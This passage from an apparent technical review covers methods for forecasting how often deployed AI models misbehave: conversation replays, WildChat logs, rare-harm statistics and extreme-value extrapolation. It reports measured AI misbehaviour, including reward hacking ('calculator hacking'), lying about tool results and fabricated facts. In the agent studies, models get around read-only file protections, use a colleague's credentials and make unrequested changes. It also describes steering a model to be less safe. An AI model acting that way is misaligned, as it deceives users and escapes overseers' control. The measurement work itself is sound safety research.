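| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast succeeded most clearly on lying about tools, which means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. GPT-5.4 did this three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the forecast was within 5% of the actual rate. Using the old model's rate as the prediction would have missed the increase. The forecast for non-violent wrongdoing was nearly as close, whereas the log-log fit to Challenging Prompts scores gave only 0.7.

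The rate of concealed uncertainty barely changed from the old model to the new one, and the replay forecast was 37% too high. For fabricated facts, the replay forecast was less than half the actual rate. In both cases, the old model's rate was a much better forecast.

### The scoring rule

To compare the methods formally, Williams and colleagues chose a scoring rule in advance. If the forecast rate is p and the judge flags K of N replies, the score is

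−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

The score measures how improbable the observed replies would be if p were the true rate, so lower is better. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true rate.

A forecast of zero would receive an infinite penalty if even one case occurred, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The team avoided this by using the same half-case smoothing as in the Challenging Prompts fit, so when no replies in 200,000 are flagged, the forecast is 0.25 per 100,000.

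For rare harms, the penalty for being wrong by a given factor is proportional to the actual rate. A 2× error incurs about a hundred times the penalty in a category with 300 cases per 100,000 as in one with 3. The forecast for fabricated facts, 2.5 times too low, therefore scored worse than the one for calculator hacking, which was 21 times too low. This scoring makes sense for someone who counts bad replies of every kind equally, but it suits a developer less well if the rare categories are also the most serious, so the multiplicative errors are worth reading alongside the scores.

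### The comparison with simpler forecasts

By this rule, the replay beat the previous-rate baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It beat Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories and on average.

The team assessed both results with a sign-flip test. It took the difference between the two methods' scores in each category, then recomputed the average difference with every possible combination of plus and minus signs. If neither method were better, the observed average should be typical of these recomputed averages. Nine categories give 512 combinations, and 24 of these produced an average at least as favourable to the replay as the observed one, so p = 24/512 = 0.047.

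| Forecasts | p, against previous rate | p, against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues made the two corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the final 0.047 as confirmatory. One was the fix that improved the Challenging Prompts fit. The other corrected GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts from 74 to 267.7 per 100,000, because the wrong figure had made the previous-rate baseline look worse than it was.

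The test also assumes the categories are independent, although they all come from one model and one replay system. A single fault in the replay could affect several categories, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

The comparison between the replay and the previous-rate baseline depends heavily on individual categories. The replay would have had the better average if the fabricated-facts category were excluded, but would have been much further behind if lying about tools were excluded instead. Twenty categories from one release are too few to determine which method is better in general.

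The replay looks stronger in the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, since it was closer than the previous-rate baseline in eight of them, compared with three of the other nine. But nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much, and the baseline is by definition wrong by at least 1.5× in those that do. This disadvantage doesn't apply to Challenging Prompts, which shares nine categories with the replay. The replay was closer than Challenging Prompts in all four of the shared categories that changed by at least 1.5×, but in only two of the other five.

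The baseline has the advantage of coming from the live product, whereas a replay may distort the rate in every category, even those where the new model behaves just like the old one. For example, when the team replayed GPT-5.2's conversations through GPT-5.2 itself, the harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, compared with 56.0 in production.

An analyst can try to correct this by multiplying the old production rate by the ratio of the new model's replay rate to the old model's. For harassment, this gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6 = 54.4, which is much closer to the actual 63.4 than the uncorrected forecast of 36.5. The correction assumes that the replay distorts both models' rates by the same factor, so it can make a forecast worse. For non-violent wrongdoing it gives 8.0, although the uncorrected forecast of 12.0 was close to the actual 11.4.

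### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. This is a form of reward hacking, where a model earns reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.2 did it in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7, a sixfold fall that would have led a developer who trusted it to think the problem was nearly solved. The actual rate was 35.2, a threefold rise.

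A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different prompts, or because the model behaves differently in the replay than in the product. In this reference's terms, either P or h has changed. Write H* for a rate measured by replay and H for one measured in production. The total error is then a product of two factors:

H*_new(P_old) / H_new(P_new) = [H*_new(P_old) / H*_new(P_new)] × [H*_new(P_new) / H_new(P_new)].

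Only the prompts differ in the first bracket, where the model and replay environment are the same, and only the environment differs in the second, where the prompts come from the same traffic. Williams and colleagues obtained the middle quantity by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which is possible only after the release. If the change in prompts halves the forecast and the environment doubles it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right, even though each error is a factor of two.

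For GPT-5.4, the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. The team found that with a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8.

The team suspects that the distortion arose mainly because the replay generated replies with different software from the live product, and it has since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem, because the result of a web search or a file operation depends on things outside the conversation. This especially affects behaviours such as browser misuse, which may disappear if the browser works differently in the replay.

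The 2.5× figure needs some caution for the same reason. The team measured the prompts' effect inside the replay, where calculator hacking was already far too rare. If new prompts made the behaviour more common only in the live browser, that increase would count as an error of the environment.

Changes in the prompts also seem to have mattered more for an earlier release. For GPT-5.2, the forecast for sexual content, based on GPT-5.1's conversations, was 37.8 per 100,000. The replay rate on GPT-5.2's own conversations was 100.3, and the production rate was 88.7. The prompts therefore account for a factor of 2.7 and the environment for only 1.1. Among the disallowed-content categories compared with Challenging Prompts, this was the only large change for which replay predicted the wrong direction, apparently because people's requests changed.

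Violent wrongdoing shows the same pattern, with a forecast of 6.2, a replay rate of 26.2 on GPT-5.2's own conversations and a production rate of 24.9. By this calculation, the prompts contributed the larger factor in seven of the nine categories of disallowed content. More recent conversations might have improved these forecasts, whereas better replay software would have made little difference. Williams and colleagues now think they should have used more recent conversations.

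### Why one replayed turn is an approximation

The replay produces a single reply to each prompt, but in real use that reply becomes part of the next prompt. Suppose every conversation has two user turns, and 1% open with a request for a violent role-play. The old model always declines, while the new model agrees half the time. Agreeing isn't harmful in itself, but when the new model agrees, its second reply is harmful 20% of the time, and none of its other replies are harmful.

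In use, 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1% of conversations then contain a harmful reply, or 50 per 100,000 replies, but the forecast is zero. When the replay starts from the opening message, the new model at worst agrees to the role-play. When it starts from the second message, the old model has already declined, so the replay never tests how the new model continues a role-play that it accepted.

The error can also go the other way. If the old model complied with a harmful request early in a conversation, the new model has to continue from that response, even though it might have refused the request.

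Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. Their error analysis supports this to some extent. They attribute a factor of at most 2.5 to prompts, and this includes the effect of earlier replies, because GPT-5.4's conversations contain its own earlier replies while the conversations behind the forecast contain GPT-5.2's. But the two models are closely related. A single turn would be a worse approximation for a new model that leads conversations somewhere quite different. Simulating more turns would require a model to play the user, and its messages could be unrealistic too.

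### Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour

The procedure includes an audit because fixed categories can't reveal a problem that nobody has thought of. The team later found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because calculator hacking was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study's data and so relatively easy to find.

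For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new type of misalignment would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000 turns. They derived this threshold from the size of the production sample, about 700,000 turns. At 2.86 per 100,000, a behaviour would appear in the sample 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten new types, the chance of missing at least one this way is at most 5%.

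The calculation assumes that the audit always detects a behaviour that appears at least ten times. The audit of GPT-5.4's production traffic found nothing new, which fits the prediction only if that assumption holds, since an audit that overlooked subtle deception would also find nothing new.

Even with a perfect audit, harm can still occur at rates below the threshold. At a million replies a day, a behaviour just under it could occur 28 times a day. A smaller replay before a release also raises the threshold. With 200,000 turns, the same calculation gives a threshold of 10 per 100,000.

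### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has published replay forecasts in several system cards, but readers can check few of them against outcomes. The GPT-5.4 system card's estimate was 46.6 harassing replies per 100,000 turns, and the production rate was 63.4. The revised forecast from April, 36.5, was further off.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives forecasts based on GPT-5.4's conversations, including one of 56 harassing replies per 100,000 turns. The card describes the method as experimental and acknowledges sometimes significant biases, which showed up when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations. It also suggests that removing identifying details from the conversations before a replay, as OpenAI does, may lead the judge to see fabricated facts where there are none.

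By the next release, the replay had changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) says OpenAI will prioritize such checks in future. It forecasts 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, which is 85% below the figure in the GPT-5.5 card. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through both models, it found about the same amount of disallowed content on average, and no significant change for harassment. Most of the apparent improvement must therefore come from changes in measurement, including the merger of the hate and harassment categories.

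The card avoids this problem by comparing one replay with another, so that distortions common to both models cancel. From this comparison, OpenAI forecast a 40% increase in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and a fall of about 40% in harmful mental-health replies. No calculator hacking appeared in the replay. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories. With ten categories and no real changes, this can produce about one false alarm on average, so an isolated significant result isn't strong evidence.

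OpenAI also measured the environment's error in advance by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with production. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content, where most errors were consistent with chance, and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour, where several were too large for chance to explain. These figures cover only the environment's share of the total error, which also depends on how requests changed after Sol's release.

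According to the card, OpenAI sampled conversations uniformly and replayed the final assistant turn. Taken literally, this gives a 200-turn conversation the same weight as a two-turn one and omits every earlier reply. The card reports the resulting rate per 100,000 turns, but it could differ from the rate over all turns.

OpenAI has had more opportunity to check forecasts for its own employees' use of coding agents, where a second model has to simulate the tools. The replay showed more severity 3 actions for Sol than for GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI says it found an increase of similar size when it monitored Sol's actual use inside the company. However, some of the replayed conversations came from employees' use of a near-final version of Sol, so this was an easier test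 than forecasting from the old model's traffic alone.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks through both Astra and Sol. The judge flagged 34 of Astra's replies at severity 3 or higher, compared with 73 of Sol's. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance if the flags are independent. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. The card doesn't include matching rates from Astra's actual use, and OpenAI cautions that employees' requests differ from those of outside users.

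## Using public chat logs when the traffic is private

A replay needs recent conversations, and usually only the developer has them. An outside evaluator, such as a university group or a government institute, can send prompts to a released model but can't see what other users send. The evaluator can run the same replay on a public log of conversations with some other chatbot, but the resulting harm rate is for the users in that log. OpenAI replayed WildChat, the public collection that Yu and colleagues used for reweighting, to test how close such a rate comes to the rate in deployment.

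### Who is in WildChat

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, a site that hosts AI applications. Users needed no account but had to agree twice to the collection and publication of their chats. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team gathered about a million conversations from some 205,000 IP addresses. The United States, Russia and China supplied nearly half of them. About 59% of the conversations had only one turn.

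Where the chatbots were available, and on what terms, affected who used them. Zhao and colleagues expect that most users came from the IT community and Reddit users are over-represented because people shared the link there. The consent screen probably deterred people with private problems, while the anonymity may have attracted people seeking content they would avoid requesting elsewhere. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat, compared with 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

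A few people can greatly change a harm rate measured on this log. One jailbreak prompt for erotic stories, known as Narotica, occurs 3,903 times but comes from 211 users. If each copy is in a separate conversation, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 375 copies. A model that complied with a third of them would produce about 125 harmful replies per 100,000 conversations from this prompt alone, which is more than GPT-5.4's entire rate for sexual content in production.

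WildChat also under-represents some common uses of ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) classifies 14.7% of Australian WildChat conversations as practical guidance, compared with 28.8% of ChatGPT use worldwide. Some of the gap may be particular to Australia, and some is probably due to WildChat's age. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that early use was mostly writing and technical help, but practical guidance and information-seeking had overtaken them by 2025.

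### WildChat forecasts and ChatGPT's production rates

Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. The resulting misbehavior rates had a mean multiplicative error of 2.44× against production, compared with 1.75× for replays of recent ChatGPT conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the one with the higher rate on WildChat also misbehaved more often in production, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

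OpenAI's blog version of the test, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), gives different figures. It reports that 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. For a forecast of 10 per 100,000, that range is about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
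| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Error | 2.44× on average | Within about 11× for 95% of forecasts |
| Comparing models within a category | 63.9% of pairs right | Average rank correlation of 0.57 |
| Error for misaligned behaviour, judge sees reasoning | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| Error for misaligned behaviour, reasoning hidden | 3.1× | 4.0× |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute their differences from the paper to the two extra models. Their list of categories also differs slightly, including biological risk but leaving out evaluation awareness and sexual content involving minors. The figures of 2.44× and 11× are compatible, because 2.44× is an average and 11× describes nearly the worst forecasts.

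Some of the error comes from the sample size. GPT-5.4's production rate for self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000, so even if WildChat's prompts produced exactly that rate, a sample of 100,000 would contain about four harmful replies on average. The forecast would have about a 15% chance of being off by more than a factor of two.

The model being tested has to continue from an old model's replies, which is another likely source of error, especially as the replies here come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues found that the chatbots' turns were toxic more often than the users' turns in April and May 2023, before an OpenAI update in June reduced the problem.

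### Agentic behaviour

Old prompts can still reveal new failures. In the WildChat replay, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate to its actual deployment.

However, WildChat generally works much less well for behaviour connected with agentic use, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group: calculator hacking, lying about tools, fabricating facts, concealing uncertainty, misrepresenting completed work and falsely promising background work. They found errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others.

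A few extreme misses must account for much of that figure. Five models and 19 categories give up to 95 forecasts, 30 of them in the agentic categories. If 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11, only about five missed by more than that, so at least 25 of the 30 agentic forecasts were within that range. The typical agentic forecast was therefore off by much less than the average, but an outsider can't tell in advance which forecasts will miss badly.

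The production rates in this test also come from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than Codex, so WildChat could be an even worse guide to how coding agents behave.

### Hiding the model's reasoning from the judge

OpenAI's judge reads the model's reasoning when it looks for misaligned behaviour, but outsiders usually can't see the raw reasoning. Some categories of misaligned behaviour depend on that reasoning by definition. For example, OpenAI counts a fact as fabricated if the model presents it as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. A judge that sees only the reply can't distinguish this from an honest mistake.

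When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning, the mean error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5× to 3.1×. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.115), but the test covered so few categories that it could easily have missed a real increase. Sheahan and Carroll found a smaller average increase, from 3.6× to 4.0×, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An outsider therefore has less reason to trust rates for behaviour that depends on what the model knew or intended. Rates for disallowed content aren't affected, because OpenAI's judge doesn't use the reasoning to assess it.

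### Comparing models from different developers

A public log lets an evaluator give every developer's model the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models to 10,000 WildChat prompts. The models came from four developers, including OpenAI. Because developers set different limits on permitted content, the judge, GPT-5.4 Thinking, had no list of categories to check against and flagged anything it judged misaligned.

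Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting ranking with Petri scores from Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Petri is an open-source tool from Anthropic that uses an automated agent to test a model in conversations with simulated users and tools, and then scores the model's behaviour. Eleven models appeared in both sets. The rank correlation was 0.973, and both rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. They had to infer the names of some models in Leike's chart from the models' release dates.

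They hadn't expected such close agreement, because Petri's invented scenarios target serious misbehaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight. In contrast, about two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user turns, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. They offer two explanations:

- Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency towards safe or unsafe behaviour that also affects high-stakes situations.
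- Petri's overall score may largely reflect common failures, such as hallucination and excessive compliance, which WildChat also detects. The agreement would then be weak evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour.

Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. Comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for deception alone would help them decide. Release dates might also explain part of the agreement, since both measures followed a similar trend over time.

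An OpenAI judge may also favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the comparison with o3 as the judge reversed only five of the 105 pairs, but o3 is an OpenAI model too and could have the same bias.

### What the evidence supports

WildChat is most useful for roughly estimating a harm rate in ordinary chat. Even a forecast off by a factor of 11 would show that GPT-5.4's production rate for harassment was far below its failure rate on Challenging Prompts.

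The evidence that public chat logs can be used to rank models is mixed. For a single category of harm, comparisons using WildChat put two OpenAI models in the wrong order in more than a third of cases. The overall WildChat ranking of 15 models agrees well with Petri's, but that doesn't show that either ranking matches what users experience.

WildChat rates aren't accurate enough for calibrated forecasts. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the production rate changed by more than 2.44× in only six of 20 categories. Assuming no change would have given a mean error of about 2.0×, so the previous model's production rate, if published, may be a better forecast than a WildChat replay.

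The validation covers only OpenAI's models and ChatGPT traffic. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others because it consists of older ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI also replayed the prompts through its full deployed system, including its safety measures, while independent researchers may have access only to the API. They can still replay the prompts, but they can't check the results against production rates without the developer's data. Other developers would have to run the comparison on their own traffic.

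### Newer chat and agent logs

Newer logs also have selection problems. WildChat-4.8M extends to July 2025, but according to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), a toxicity filter reduced the public version from about 4.8 million conversations to 3.2 million. A harm rate from this version would probably be too low, because the filter removes many of the conversations most likely to lead to harmful replies. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only conversations from before September 2024, because later data contain huge spikes in activity that doesn't look like ordinary conversation. With that cut-off, the log ends only four months later than the original.

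*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations, running to October 2025, that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had made public through shared links. But people choose which conversations to share, and they may leave out embarrassing ones. In ShareGPT, an older collection of shared chats, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 0.16% of user turns, compared with 6.05% in WildChat.

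*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who installed a logging tool and agreed to publish the results. About 69% come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *AgentLogs* (2026) points out that developers also have to commit the logs to their code repositories, which biases the sample towards successful sessions. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average success rating in their data, 73.2 out of 100, would fall to 58.6 if 20% of all sessions were failures that developers had abandoned without logging.

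AgentLogs itself is much larger, with 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular GitHub repositories. Nearly all the sessions come from GitHub's Copilot agent, so an evaluator of another company's agent would still have to assume that its users make similar requests.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, used SWE-chat to test newer models. They cut 100 real sessions partway through, and an auditing model then played the user and the tools for up to three exchanges. They took at most four sessions from any one repository, because a random draw would have taken about 30 from a single repository. A judge found the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals, and more realistic than sessions the auditing model generated from scratch.

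Misbehaviour rates depended heavily on the scenario. When a task required changing a read-only file, the three models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94% of sessions. When the user only asked questions, they made unrequested changes in 6 to 31%, and when their own credentials failed, they used a colleague's in 1 to 6%. Each model had the highest rate of the three in one scenario. Adding a written rule against changing read-only files reduced the bypass rate to zero for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and to 13% for Kimi K3.

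Lim and Neo's auditor steered each session into one of these situations. To turn the results into deployment rates, an analyst would need to know how often users' sessions run into a read-only file or a rejected credential, and how often their projects include such a rule.

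## Estimating harms too rare to show up in the sample

A test can use the right prompts and still miss a harm because it has too few of them. A harm that occurs once in a million replies has a 90% chance of never appearing in a replay of 100,000 conversations. An analyst who finds no harmful replies therefore has to work out how high the rate could still be. If that upper limit is too high to be useful, the analyst needs a method that gets more information from each prompt than whether a single reply was harmful.

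### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester draws n independent prompts from Q, judges one reply to each and finds no harm. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It uses ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p and ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174. For 2,100 prompts, the largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviews, it is 0.14%. A replay of 200,000 turns with no flags would lower it to 1.5 per 100,000.

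Kaur also asks how often a model with a given harm rate would pass a test of a given size, and calls such a pass a false certification.

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

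A model that gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000 would pass a 520-prompt test 59% of the time. The probability that a model which has passed is that bad is a different quantity, which also depends on the analyst's estimate of how likely that rate was before the test.

Kaur handles this by comparing a high rate p with an acceptable rate half as large. A clean test multiplies the odds in favour of the high rate by

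[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

With 520 prompts and a high rate of 1 in 1,000, the factor is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still give the high rate a probability of 44% after a clean test, so the test is almost no evidence about a harm this rare. With a high rate of 1 in 100, the factor is 0.07 and the probability falls to 7%, so the same result is strong evidence about a more common harm.

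### How many prompts a claim needs

Solving for n gives the number of clean prompts that a claim requires. Kaur's table, slightly shortened, covers four possible values of the high rate:

| What the clean test should achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the high rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
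| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The appropriate row depends on the stakes. A regulator needs the last row if they start with even odds that the model is safe and think releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

If no one can run more than N prompts, then for harms rarer than about 1.4/N, even finding no harmful outputs can't halve the odds. For N = 100,000, that threshold is 1.4 per 100,000. Kaur argues that for harms suspected to be rarer than this, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

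The boundary depends on the sample size and the standard of proof. OpenAI judged about 700,000 production turns from GPT-5.4, and a clean test of that size would lower the boundary to 0.2 per 100,000. But with 100,000 prompts, a clean test can cut the odds tenfold only for rates above 4.6 per 100,000, which is higher than GPT-5.4's production rate for self-harm (3.7).

Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence with far fewer trials. In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold, as much as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would if the high rate were 1 in 1,000. The evidence comes from the gap between the two percentages, so a failed campaign would provide none if the attack also succeeded against 90% of acceptable models. A failed campaign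 helps show whether the model is safe against that attack, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often users will receive harmful replies.

### Related prompts

The figures so far assume independent prompts. When prompts come in families of m and outcomes within a family have correlation ρ, the standard correction divides the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In the earlier example, with families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, this reduced the effective sample size from 520 to 153. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 1.9% instead of 0.57%.

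This is only a rough guide, because the correction applies to the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing zero. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own harm probability drawn from a beta distribution. With the same families and correlation, this gives an upper limit of about 1.2%. It also raises the chance of passing the test from 59% to 77% for a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

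Both limits apply to the evaluation rate, and carrying them over to traffic still requires a maximum importance weight.

### Small rates and large numbers of prompts

If N prompts arrive independently from traffic with harm rate H, the expected number of harmful replies is N·H, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − H)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−N·H).

For a rate of one in a million, the two grow as follows:

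| Prompts | Expected harmful replies | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 7,000,000 | 7 | 99.9% |

The expected number of harms, N·H, is nearly equal to the chance of at least one harm only while both are small. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues use N·H as the chance of at least one harm in a million prompts. With H at one in a million, that would make a harm certain, but the actual chance is 63%. A product with a million prompts a day would still have a 37% chance of getting through a day without an incident, and almost no chance of getting through a week.

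Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak that looks useless after thousands of attempts in an evaluation but works after perhaps a million in real use. For harms that add up, such as rude replies, the forecast should give the expected number of harmful outputs. The chance of at least one matters more when a single failure could be catastrophic.

Measuring rare harms also requires a very accurate judge. If the true rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, it will raise ten false alarms for each real case. People can recheck the flagged replies, but they won't see the harmful ones the judge missed.

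### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast failures from a test in which no reply was harmful. They estimate the harm probability h(x) for each test prompt, sort the values, and extrapolate from the largest to prompts rarer than any in the test. h(x) is more informative than a single harmless reply because it distinguishes a prompt that nearly produced harm from one that never will.

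They do this on a transformed scale, ψ = −log(−log h(x)), which rises with h and spreads out the tiny values. The forecast then follows in four steps:

1. Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random draws follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the probability of a value below ψ is exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β)).
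2. The probability of a value above ψ is 1 minus this. Far out in the tail it is approximately exp(−(ψ − μ)/β), and the original scores have a tail of the same form. The logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ is therefore a straight line in ψ, with slope −1/β.
3. Let ψₙ be the score that only the top 1/n of prompts exceed. Setting the share equal to 1/n gives ψₙ = μ + β log n.
4. Undoing the transformation gives −log hₙ = C·n^(−β), where C = e^(−μ) and hₙ is the harm probability that the top 1/n of prompts exceed.

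Jones and colleagues fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test.

The last formula means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log h by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have a harm probability above 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% above 10⁻⁴. Going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% then cuts −log h by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase also cuts it by a third, it will be 2.67 for the top prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for the top prompt in 100,000. These values correspond to forecast harm probabilities of 0.002 and 0.017, even though sampling one reply to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly have produced no harmful replies.

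For the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests wrote 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest harm probability among up to 90,000 prompts. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the share was 72%.

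A margin of one order of magnitude is generous, since a forecast of 1% meets it if the true probability is anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so the forecasts that missed must have been far off. Many of these involved probabilities too small for the error to matter in practice. The method did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also gave false reassurance less often, underestimating the highest harm probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

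Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, rather than for h(x) itself. Jones and colleagues used this measure to save computation, since they could calculate it from the model's token probabilities without any sampling. A harmful answer worded differently wouldn't count. In a smaller experiment, they sampled repeatedly from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any reply that contained the keyword. There the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

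These estimates assume that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues increase only the number of prompts and leave shifts in distribution to later work. They suggest building the test from past usage or a small beta release, but acknowledge that adversaries may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it.

A mismatch between the test and traffic is easy to correct if it consists only of extra harmless prompts in the traffic. Suppose only 1% of traffic resembles the prompts in the invented test, and the rest is harmless. A million traffic prompts then contain 10,000 of the tested kind, so the right forecast for the worst of them is 0.002. Setting n to a million would give 0.065, about 30 times too high. The correction requires knowing what share of traffic resembles the test, and it can't account for dangerous kinds of prompt that the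 test lacks.

Even a perfect forecast of the worst prompts would miss most of model B's harmful replies, which come from ordinary prompts.

### Sampling replies from a modified model

Any method based on h(x) has to measure it, which is expensive when it is small. If h(x) is 0.0001, then 10,000 replies contain one harmful reply on average. Angell and colleagues sample from a version of the model that they have made less safe, and correct for the change. If k replies yᵢ come from a modified model q instead of the original model p, the estimate is

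ĥ(x) = (1/k) Σ [p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)] · J(x, yᵢ),

where J is again the judge's label. This is importance weighting applied to replies instead of prompts. Because the analyst has both models, the weights are exact.

Suppose h(x) is 0.0001 and the modified model gives harmful replies 20% of the time. A thousand replies from the original model would contain 0.1 harmful ones on average, while a thousand from the modified model would contain about 200. If each of those 200 is 2,000 times as likely under the modified model as under the original, each counts as 1/2,000, and the estimate is (200 × 1/2,000)/1,000 = 0.0001.

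To make the modified model, Angell and colleagues compute the average difference between the original's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples. They multiply this difference by a chosen strength and add it to the activations while the model writes. The strength must be high enough to make harmful replies more common, but if it is too high, the model produces harmful replies that the original would hardly ever write, which makes the importance weights erratic. They therefore also let the original model influence each token, or take over after the first few tokens, and tune these settings on a tenth of the prompts.

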